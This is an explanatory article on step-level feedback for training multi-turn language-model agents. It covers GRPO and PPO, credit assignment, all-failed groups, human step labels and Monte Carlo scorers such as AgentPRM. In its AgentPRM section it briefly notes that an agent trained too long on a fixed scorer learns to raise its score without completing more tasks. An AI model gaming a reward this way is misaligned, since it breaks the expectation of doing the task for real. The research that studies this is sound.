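# Step-by-step feedback from teacher models in the training of multi-turn language-model agents

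## Multi-turn agents and the problem of a single reward at the end

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by acting in an environment, such as a simulated house, an online shop or a folder of computer code. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next command, sometimes for a hundred rounds. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, and a program checks at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded. That single result is then the only feedback on everything the agent did during the attempt. Process supervision adds feedback on individual rounds. This feedback can come from people, from models trained to score steps, or from a model (the teacher) that is stronger than the one being trained (the student).

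### A household task in seven turns

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent operates by typing commands. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it on an existing simulator of rooms and objects. *ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a record of a small model, with 3 billion parameters, following the instruction to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The model read a description of the room, which included two countertops, a microwave and a coffee machine, and then took seven actions.

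| Turn | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to countertop 1 | the agent sees several objects, mug 1 among them |
| 2 | take mug 1 from countertop 1 | the agent holds the mug |
| 3 | go to microwave 1 | the microwave is closed |
| 4 | open microwave 1 | the microwave is open and empty |
| 5 | heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | the mug is hot |
| 6 | go to coffeemachine 1 | the coffee machine is empty |
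| 7 | move mug 1 to coffeemachine 1 | the task is complete, with a reward of 10 |

Each row is one *turn*, or step, in which the agent reads an observation, writes some reasoning and a command, and receives a new observation from the environment. The table leaves out the reasoning, which is ordinary text. Before turn 3, for example, the model wrote that it now had the mug and needed to heat it. *Trial and Error* (2024) instructs its agent to write a thought and then an action, and explains that the reply "Nothing happened" means the command was invalid. The environment replies normally to a valid command, even a useless one.

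An agent is given a task x, and at each turn t it receives an observation oₜ and produces a response aₜ. The *history* at turn t is everything so far, hₜ = (x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ). The *policy*, π, is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response aₜ given hₜ. A *trajectory*, τ, is the full record of one attempt, and the *outcome reward*, R(τ), is a single score for the whole trajectory, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each response is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes two levels of decision, one over turns and one over the tokens within a turn. Most earlier reinforcement learning on language models worked only at the token level, on a single response.

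### Demonstrations and rewards

The simplest way to train an agent is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect trajectories in which a person or a stronger model did the task well, then adjust the student's parameters to raise the probability of every token the demonstrator wrote, given all the text before it. They do this by minimising the sum of −log π(token | preceding text) over those tokens. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model of 122 billion parameters attempt each of 3,200 tasks once, discarded the failures, and fine-tuned models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on the rest. Every token of a demonstration provides a training signal. But the student practises only in situations the demonstrator reached, and its own first mistake can take it outside them, a problem called distribution shift.

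Reinforcement learning instead trains the student on its own attempts. It makes an action more likely if the outcome that followed was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the actual and expected outcomes is the *advantage*, A. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected outcome.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second predictor, the value function, to estimate from the current situation how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the smaller of r·A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a good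 action has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, and the same method without the limit averaged −0.39.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value function. For language models that function is usually another network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and takes the group's average as the expectation:

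Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in attempt i, in every turn, receives the same Aᵢ. The clipped update then works much as in PPO.

### One reward for every turn

The mug record belongs to a group of eight attempts, four of which succeeded. In one of the failed attempts, the agent found no mug and heated a cup instead. For this group, the GRPO formula gives each successful attempt an advantage of about +1 and each failed attempt about −1. The agent's mistake of taking a cup and its competent use of the microwave afterwards therefore both receive about −1, although nearly identical microwave commands receive about +1 in the attempt that used a mug.

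The final reward also doesn't distinguish necessary turns from wasted ones when the agent succeeds. Shridhar and colleagues wrote a rule-based expert that splits this type of task into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. Opening the microwave is not a separate subgoal. Turn 4 may have been necessary or wasted, but the final reward is 10 either way, and GRPO strengthens turn 4 exactly as much as turn 5.

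*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps caused the result. An outcome reward solves it in the long run, because a useless command appears in both successes and failures, so its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. But this takes many attempts, and more as tasks get longer. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such a trajectory fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. Even a correct judgment of a turn would not identify which of its tokens mattered.

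PPO can in principle do better, because a good value function would predict a lower reward after the agent picked up the cup. But the value function has to learn this from the same final rewards. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also links sparse rewards on long tasks to thought collapse, in which the agent's reasoning becomes incomplete, inconsistent and repetitive.

### When all attempts fail

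Suppose an agent succeeds at some task 2% of the time and GRPO samples eight independent attempts. The probability that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Every reward in such a group is 0, so the average reward and every advantage are also 0. The update may still include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but it contains nothing about the task. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, stress that the advantages are exactly zero, not merely small. Some refinements of GRPO compare individual steps across attempts, but they fail here too, because each step's value is derived from the final reward of 0.

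The remaining 15% of groups nearly always contain exactly one success. Every token in the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and every token in the seven failures gets −0.38. On average, the agent needs almost seven groups, or about 54 attempts, to produce one group that carries any information about how to do the task.

An agent can choose correctly at most turns and still rarely complete a task. If a task takes seven turns and a single error means failure, an agent that chooses correctly 57% of the time at each turn will succeed in about 2% of its attempts. Yang and colleagues analyse a chain of this kind, in which the success rate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

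Larger groups are less likely to fail completely, but they require more computation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, and at a 2% success rate, a group of that size would fail completely only 27% of the time. But each answer was a single response of at most 1,024 tokens. One model that Hou and colleagues trained averaged 83.7 turns per attempt at a software task, so 64 attempts at a single task would take more than 5,000 turns.

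Such groups occur in practice. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a group of eight failures by an agent that could run code in an interpreter. Four attempts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth stopped after a single failed call. The other three ran the interpreter up to the limit of eight turns and settled on a program with a design flaw. A tutor would comment differently on these failures, but GRPO's gradient for the group was zero. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a more drastic case in an agent that reads documents for evidence. By step 200 of a GRPO run, badly formatted output had taken over and every attempt received the same penalty of −2.0, so every group had zero advantage and the model had no signal from which to recover.

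Very easy tasks also provide no training signal, since eight successes are as uniform as eight failures. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that for success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both outcomes. Trainers often filter out uniform groups or the tasks likely to produce them. *DAPO* (2025) restricts its objective to groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained its GRPO baseline for software agents on 293 tasks of moderate difficulty, while the full training set held 2,338. Such filtering saves computation, but it also removes the tasks the agent most needs to learn. Practice on other tasks may eventually raise the success rate on the hard ones, but an all-failed group contributes nothing to that improvement.

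Hou and colleagues' results give a sense of how much this reduces final ability. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 11.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. GRPO alone raised this to 15.9%, fine-tuning on the larger model's successful trajectories to 21.5%, and fine-tuning followed by GRPO to 24.4%. With a stronger 9-billion-parameter model that began at 53.2%, the two methods were nearly equal, with GRPO alone reaching 58.4% and fine-tuning 57.9%. This is what one would expect if GRPO needs some successes to learn from. It isn't proof, because the fine-tuned models also learned from a much larger model's work, and on a test of web research fine-tuning stayed ahead of GRPO for both models. A narrower measurement also supports this explanation. Of a fixed set of software tasks that had initially failed, GRPO brought 8.1% to success, and the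 figure rose to 18.9% when the larger model supplied short stretches of work in the middle of failed attempts.

### The test environments

How thin the reward is depends on the environment, and a handful of environments recur throughout this research.

ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks of six types, with 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones. The reward is all or nothing. Shridhar and colleagues allowed 50 steps per attempt, while Choudhury and the *ECOS* experiments allowed 30. Another version shows the agent pictures of the rooms instead of text.

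WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys. In one task from the *ECOS* record, the agent must buy a red women's dress in size large, made of polyester and spandex, for under 40 dollars. A purchase that matches part of the request earns a fraction of the reward, so the agent can still learn from differences within a group of attempts when none fully succeeds.

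ScienceWorld is a text simulation of elementary-school science. The agent moves between rooms and handles equipment to carry out experiments, such as boiling a liquid or testing whether an object conducts electricity.

Points24 is a card game for models that can read images. The agent looks at playing cards and tries to build a formula that equals 24, adding one number or operator per turn. Wei and colleagues note that an attempt sometimes takes more than ten steps and that the game tests card recognition and arithmetic together.

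SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent searches the code, edits it and submits a change, which counts as a success if the project's tests pass. The benchmark is no longer a good measure of what the best models can do. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. It is still usable for comparing training methods that start from the same small model, because each method starts with the same prior exposure to the problems.

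### The forms and sources of step feedback

In the earlier example, the agent finds no mug and decides to take a cup. Feedback on that turn could be a score, say 0.1 for taking the cup when continuing the search would have earned 0.8. The teacher could also rewrite the agent's reasoning to point out that a cup is not a mug and that the other countertop is still unsearched, and the student would train on the rewritten version. Or the teacher could return, for every token in the student's original text, the probability that it would have written the same token. The word "cup" after "take" would get a low probability, and training would make the student less likely to write it there.

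Each form of feedback is used differently in training. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for step scores, which normalises the scores of all steps in the group together and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A bad score for taking the cup therefore counts against that turn and the ones before it, but not against the later turns with the microwave. The teacher's corrected text serves as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. With token probabilities, the training signal is the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's at each position, which makes it by far the most detailed of the three.

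Not every source can provide every form of feedback. People can score or rewrite a step, but their time is expensive and they cannot give a probability for each token. A *process reward model*, which is trained to score steps, provides only scores. It can learn from human labels or from the results of many attempts, as Choudhury's did on ALFWorld. A large external model can judge or rewrite a step, and can also grade every token if its owner exposes the probabilities. Li and colleagues point out that token-level grading is unavailable with proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini, which makes them black-box teachers.

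Any of these signals can let the agent learn from a group of attempts that all failed, provided the signal differs between steps or attempts. The exact choice of signal seems to matter more than *CIGPO* implies when it suggests that the choice may be secondary to having enough variation. Yang and colleagues gave failed attempts credit for reaching observations they had not seen before, which improved training on ALFWorld and WebShop. But when they resumed failed attempts from where they had ended, those that had seen more were only slightly more likely to succeed, and the difference was not statistically significant. An agent can search the whole kitchen and still be holding the wrong object, as in the failed attempt with the cup.

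## What makes a step good, and what people can label

Anyone who scores a single step has to decide what the score measures. A step is *correct* if it contains no error, judged by what the agent knew at the time. It is *valuable* if it leaves the agent with a high chance of completing the task, and it makes *progress* if it raises that chance. When the agent in the earlier example finds no mug and takes a cup, the step fails all three standards. Many other steps meet one standard and fail another, so the choice of standard changes what the agent learns.

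### Correctness, value and progress

Correctness is a matter of judgment, but value and progress have exact definitions. Let s be the situation at some turn (the history so far) and a the action the agent takes there. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use the standard definition of value from reinforcement learning:

Q(s, a) = the expected outcome reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy π to the end

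If success earns 1 and failure 0, Q is simply the probability of success. The value of the situation itself, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions the policy might choose there. Progress is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Progress is the advantage again, computed for one step instead of a whole attempt. If the environment responds predictably and gives a reward only at the end, V(s) equals the Q of the previous action, so progress is the change in Q from one turn to the next. Over a whole trajectory, these changes add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start, so progress divides the outcome among the steps, as credit assignment requires.

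A step can have a high value (Q), meaning the agent is likely to succeed after it, without making progress. For example, an agent at the coffee machine with a hot mug will almost certainly succeed, even after a pointless trip to the sink. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a case where one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A search that keeps the steps with the highest Q keeps the first and discards the second.

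Opening the wrong cupboard is a harder case. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in any of four cupboards, the agent has time to open two, and it will certainly finish the task if it finds the mug. Its chance of success is 1/2. It opens a cupboard, which is empty, and now has one try left among three, so its chance falls to 1/3. The step was correct because no other action was better. It looks like a mistake in hindsight because of the drop, which was bad luck. The step's expected progress was zero, because the expected chance of success after opening a cupboard was 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as before.

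The agent also learned something. If it had spent the turn looking again at a countertop it had already searched, it would have had one try left for four cupboards, only a 1/4 chance of success. Looking at the countertop again is not an error. When plenty of turns are left, it does no harm and its progress is zero, but near the turn limit it uses up one of the agent's tries.

These calculations use only what the agent knows when it acts. Developers who estimate value by restarting the same room many times get a different answer, because the mug is in the same place every time. Their estimate of 1/3 for opening the empty cupboard therefore depends on where the mug actually is, which the agent didn't know when it chose the cupboard.

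### Good for whom?

Both definitions depend on the policy that takes the remaining steps. Suppose most mugs are in closed cupboards, and a weak agent often concludes that a cupboard is empty without opening it. An expert might succeed 90% of the time by going to the cupboards first and 60% of the time by trying the open shelves, while the weak agent might succeed 20% and 50% of the time. Going to the cupboards is then the better step for the expert but the worse one for the weak agent, even though it is not an error for either.

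Setlur and colleagues explain why the strongest available model can be a poor choice for measuring progress. A very capable solver succeeds after good and bad steps alike, so its chance of success barely changes and nearly every step scores about zero. A very weak solver also gives scores near zero, because it fails after any step. The agent's own policy doesn't help either, because adding its own advantages to the reward gives the same update in reinforcement learning as the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a separate policy, which can be weaker than the agent's but must succeed more often after the agent's good steps than after its bad ones. On mathematics problems, this made reinforcement learning five to six times more sample-efficient than outcome rewards alone.

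### Step labels in mathematics

The best-known collection of human step labels comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line. They paid people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step met the same conditions and also moved towards the solution. All other steps were negative. Labellers saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. Before starting the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

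The project collected 1,085,590 labels. About 800,000 remained after the researchers removed quality checks and unfinished work, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were wrong but convincing. The labelling ran in ten rounds, and between rounds the researchers retrained their scoring model and then sent people the wrong solutions it rated highest. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as selecting them at random.

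The scoring model then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 unseen problems, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of them. The researchers also trained a model only on whether final answers were right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote.

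These two models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome model from about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, in which the large scoring model replaced human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. These results concern only the selection of finished solutions, and the study did not train the model that wrote them.

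The distinction between positive and neutral mattered little for that purpose. Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2%, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%. It mattered more in an early phase of the project, when labellers built solutions one step at a time and could continue from a neutral step if there was no positive one. Many of those solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress. An agent also has to choose its next step before it knows how the attempt will end, so this early phase is probably the closer parallel.

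### Why actions are harder to mark than equations

Anything that follows from a false line in a mathematical derivation is unreliable, so Lightman and colleagues could stop labelling at the first error. An agent can recover from some errors. For example, a web agent that clicks the wrong button can press "back" and lose only a turn. Other errors are more serious than a false line in a derivation because the agent can't undo them, as when it sends an email or permanently deletes a file. A necessary step can also look like a mistake. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. Someone who judged that step by its distance from the comment box would mark it down.

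A correct result is also weak evidence that the steps leading to it were good. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinating model sent questions to two helpers. It queried one about notable American character actors and got "Charlie Chaplin" after four rounds of searching, then repeated the query and got "Marlon Brando" after four more. A query about who owned a certain radio station returned the name Bill McCutcheon, and the coordinating model then checked whether he was an actor. The helper's reasoning identified him as a software engineer, but its answer was "yes". The final answer, Bill McCutcheon, was right, so an outcome reward would strengthen every step of the run.

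### AgentProcessBench

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted step labels to agents that use tools. Its 200 tasks come from four existing benchmarks and involve answering questions by searching, researching on the open web, calling software functions and serving simulated customers. Five models attempted each task, giving 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total. Two people labelled each trajectory independently and then settled their differences by discussion. The labellers all had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models.

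A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A sensible request for a web page that fails to load gets 0. Repeating a failed action without changing anything usually lowers the score from 0 to −1. Fan and colleagues, who gave models the same job, also told them to judge each step only on the information available at that point. Under these rules, opening the empty cupboard would get 0 or perhaps +1.

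Another rule gives −1 to every later step that depends on an error, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the household example, taking the cup gets −1, and so does the competent use of the microwave that follows, just as under GRPO. Heating the wrong object contributes nothing, so it shouldn't earn credit. But the chance of success is already low once the agent has taken the cup, and heating the cup hardly lowers that chance further. The −1 for these later turns therefore reflects their low value, even though their progress is close to zero.

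Fan and colleagues tested the rule by having models choose the best of eight attempts at web research tasks, with and without the rule. Dropping it cut one model's accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% and a second's from 58.5% to 52.8%, but raised a third's from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages all fit a test of 53 questions. If that was the test's size, the differences are seven, three and two questions, which are too few to settle whether the rule helps.

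The labels confirm that outcome rewards give many steps the wrong credit. In failed attempts, the share of correct steps ranged from 25.5% on search questions to 64.3% on function calls. In successful attempts, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were wrong. However, the share of correct steps can't replace the outcome as a measure. The weakest of the five models had a fairly high share because it gave up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

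Fan and colleagues then tested how well 20 models could reproduce the human labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, matched 81.6% of them. GPT-5.2 with reasoning matched 71.0%, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters matched 35.3%. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and the best model did so in 65.8% of trajectories. Accuracy fell further on the longest quarter of trajectories, by 11 to 22 percentage points for first errors. The two models that Fan and colleagues examined most closely rated steps too highly, often marking neutral ones as good. Today's leading models are newer than all 20 and may well do better. They may still mislabel neutral steps, though, because whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent later does with the result.

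### How far people agree

The two labellers in AgentProcessBench gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement is chance, because most steps in most successful attempts are simply correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues report a κ of 0.767, which is substantial agreement by the usual conventions and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps. But both labellers in a pair could see official solutions and the same proposed labels from three language models. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' proposals, it agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, about five points below the original labellers' agreement with each other. Fan and colleagues conclude that the proposals mainly made the work easier, but the drop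 could also mean that the proposals pulled the two labellers' judgments slightly closer together.

People agree much less when nobody gives them common rules. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to mark the steps that caused failure in 289 runs by teams of agents, and deliberately gave them no guidance on what a good run looks like. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. These figures leave out the many steps that no expert marked, so they exaggerate the contrast with 89.1%. Still, the disagreements were often reasonable. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code, so the same step can be a mistake under one plan but sensible under the other.

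The problem remains even with a stricter definition. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to identify the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a question about value, so the experts had to imagine how a corrected run would have continued. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

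Rules can get annotators to agree by settling doubtful cases in advance, but projects settle them differently. The guidelines of *CodeTracer* (2026) count a partly correct change to a program as incorrect by default, while AgentProcessBench gives 0 to steps whose effect is unclear. A scoring model trained on both would get contradictory labels for the same kind of step. Labels can also be inconsistent within a single project. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found labels in TRAIL, an established dataset, where the annotator's written justification contradicted the passage marked as an error.

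### Cost and speed

Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025) received $12.66 per trajectory, each of which took 30 to 40 minutes. Four rounds of checking followed, and *MAADBench* (2026) estimates the full cost at about $38 per trajectory, assuming 115 minutes of work at $20 an hour. By the same method, it estimates that the labels of Zhang, Yin and colleagues cost $9.20 per run, based on 84.3 hours of work on 184 runs. Those labels identify only one decisive error per run and don't cover every step.

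The experts hired by In and colleagues took about 31 minutes to label every step of a run. Runs averaged 33 steps, so each step took a little under a minute. If a developer wanted such labels during reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each of 3,200 tasks (the number of tasks Hou and colleagues used to collect demonstrations), there would be 25,600 attempts to label. With one person labeling each attempt, this would take about 13,200 hours and cost $264,000 at $20 an hour. Training would also have to pause for the labels before each update, or use out-of-date ones.

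Many researchers who study agents now have a language model draft labels or point out likely errors before a person decides. *Failure as a Process* (2026) calls purely manual labelling of its 63,000 steps "prohibitively expensive", so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people checked each one against the full trajectory. *SearchAuditor* (2026) used the same model to point annotators to likely errors in failed searches that averaged 65,100 tokens, and one person made the final decision on each. Huang and colleagues report that a model can label a whole run in three to five seconds for a fraction of a cent per call. Two models agreed on 91% of answers in their test, but the test had only 22 answers, and both models could be wrong where they agreed.

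Human labels may still be better for some purposes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared scoring models trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples from Lightman and colleagues' dataset with others trained on 860,000 automatically labelled examples. The automatic labels came either from a language model or from how often a solution succeeded when continued from each step. The models trained on human labels were best at locating errors, despite having the least data. They came last at choosing the best of eight solutions, though only 0.4 percentage points behind those trained on the language model's labels. The solutions also differed between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling method.

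### Labels that age

A fixed set of labels covers only the mistakes of the agents whose trajectories were labeled. As training removes those mistakes, the agent reaches new situations and makes new mistakes that the labels don't cover. *MAADBench* therefore expects error detectors trained on older trajectories to get worse. To address this, it generates puzzles together with their answers, so that a program can label each new trajectory at almost no cost. This works only where the designers know the right answer to every step in advance.

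A label can also become outdated when the step itself hasn't changed, because people's ratings can depend on how the agent behaved earlier. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, each person saw the dog either walk straight through the forbidden squares, take a safe detour or take the best route. In the third round, everyone saw it take the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares rated the first step of the detour at 9.8 on average. Those who had seen the detour before rated the same step at −18.3, and those who had seen the best route rated it at −10.8.

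*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that earlier methods assumed people rate an action against a fixed ideal. Participants' ratings seem instead to measure progress relative to what the learner usually did. Detailed rules like those of AgentProcessBench probably reduce this effect, but progress labels still go out of date as the agent improves. Once an agent always opens the microwave before using it, doing so has zero advantage, and a detour that was once better than the agent's usual behavior is now worse. A correctness label lasts longer, because taking a cup when the task asks for a mug is still wrong after the agent improves, but it can't show that the agent has improved.

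## Step scores computed from final outcomes

Hiring people to label individual steps is expensive, and their labels go out of date as the agent improves. A program that checks final results costs little to run and can run again after every update. Many developers therefore compute step scores from those results instead, assuming that a step is good if attempts that pass through it tend to succeed.

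### Finishing the task from every turn

The most direct method is *Monte Carlo labelling*, which estimates Q, the chance of success after a step, by trial. To label one trajectory, a developer does the following:

1. Return the environment to its state just after turn t.
2. Let a policy, usually the agent's own, finish the task from there K separate times.
3. Record the share of successes as the value of turn t.
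4. Repeat this for every other turn.

Suppose the agent in the household example resumes five times from the point where it took the cup. In one run it corrects the mistake by going back for a mug, so the step gets a score of 0.2. The developer usually trains a process reward model on many such labels, and that model can then score new steps without restarts.

Each label is a rough estimate. Its standard error is √(Q(1 − Q)/K), which is about 0.2 for a true value of 0.3 and K = 5. A step with a 30% chance of success gets a 0 about one time in six, because all five continuations fail. Progress is even harder to measure, because it is the difference between two such estimates. Its standard error here would be about 0.29, which is larger than either change (0.05 and 0.20) in Setlur and colleagues' example.

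The number of extra turns to generate grows with the square of the trajectory's length. If a trajectory has 50 turns and every continuation also ends at turn 50, a continuation from turn 1 takes 49 more turns, one from turn 2 takes 48, and so on. That makes 1,225 turns with one continuation per step, or 6,125 with five.

| Continuations per step (K) | Standard error at Q = 0.3 | Further turns for a 50-turn trajectory |
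|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 6,125 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 24,500 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 98,000 |

Even the setup in the first row takes as much computation as 122 fresh attempts at the task. The labels are right on average, so a scoring model trained on enough of them can even out much of the noise, but developers still have to run the continuations. The method also needs an environment that developers can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated house but may not be on a live website.

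A coarser version gives a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues used this rule with 16 continuations when they tested Monte Carlo labelling. With that many, a step from which each continuation has a 5% chance of success gets a 1 more than half the time, so a 1 shows only that success is still possible. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that a policy can reach the right result from a wrong step. For an agent, a high score for such a step is partly appropriate, since an error it can easily undo does little harm. But a scorer trained on these labels will be poor at identifying errors.

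### Training the scorer and the agent in turn

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), an early use of Monte Carlo labels for agents. The agent follows an expert's trajectory and proposes its own actions along the way. IPR uses Monte Carlo estimates to find where the agent's action is worse than the expert's, then trains the agent on these pairs of better and worse actions before the next round. IPR beat strong baselines on three agent tasks, but it needs expert trajectories.

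Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, needs neither expert trajectories nor restarts. The agent attempts each task several times from the beginning, and a table groups the attempts by situation and action:

Q̂(s, a) = the average final reward of all attempts in which the agent took action a in situation s

A discount makes later rewards count for less, so quick successes score higher. The scorer, a language model, then learns to predict these averages by minimising −[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)], which is lowest when its prediction Q equals Q̂. Finally, the agent trains to maximise

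E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(π, π_previous)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the previous policy's. This penalty matters because the scorer was trained only on situations that the previous policy reached. In practice, the agent writes two responses to the same situation, the scorer ranks them, and *direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The improved agent then collects new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

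Choudhury started from a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters that solved 64.9% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. Three rounds of training raised this to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. The final agent reached 91.0% when it wrote 16 candidate responses at every turn and used the highest-scoring one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, solved 65.7% and 76.1% with the same prompt but no training. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the final outcome alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the step scores.

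The averages are less informative than they may look, because two attempts share a situation only if their histories match. Histories soon diverge, and after that each step's average contains a single attempt, so its label is just that attempt's result. When Choudhury limited the data to 10,000 attempts, about three per training task, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Mixing in the advantages of a separate, mediocre policy steadied the training:

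target = (1 − α) · Q + α · A_reference, with α = 0.5

The reference policy solved only 65% of tasks, but Choudhury estimated its values from 70,000 of its attempts. The agent later solved 82%. Separately, an agent trained for too long on a fixed scorer learns to raise its score without completing more tasks.

### Learning from attempts without restarts

Xi and colleagues' method has the same name, AgentPRM, but was developed separately. It replaces the extra continuations with the scorer's own predictions. If the scorer already predicts fairly well how an attempt will end from turn 12, its prediction there is useful evidence about turn 11. This is *temporal-difference learning*, and Xi and colleagues combine predictions from all later turns. Without discounting, their formulas reduce to the following target for turn t of a T-turn attempt with final reward R:

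target = (1 − λ)(Qₜ + λQₜ₊₁ + λ²Qₜ₊₂ + …) + λ^(T−t) · R

The terms in the bracket are the scorer's current predictions up to turn T − 1. With λ = 0.95, as in the experiments, ten turns before the end the final result makes up 60% of the target and predictions make up the rest. These predictions vary less than a single result because they reflect many attempts, but early in training they are often wrong.

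The scorer learns to match these targets (the authors call this "promise") and also to match their change from one turn to the next ("progress"):

loss = ½(Qₜ − targetₜ)² + β[(Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁) − (targetₜ − targetₜ₋₁)]²

The second term penalizes two errors in opposite directions more than two in the same direction. For example, a scorer that is 0.1 too high on both turns still measures the progress between them correctly.

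Xi and colleagues tested the scorer mainly by using it to guide a search. An agent with 3 billion parameters kept its eight best partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. In WebShop, it succeeded 76.0% of the time with the new scorer and 54.5% with one trained to give every step its attempt's final reward. The gain was 12 points in TextCraft, a crafting game, and less than one point in BabyAI, where an agent moves objects around a grid. Removing only the progress term also lowered performance. In BabyAI and TextCraft, agents trained by reinforcement learning improved faster and more steadily when the scorer provided the reward than they did with the alternatives.

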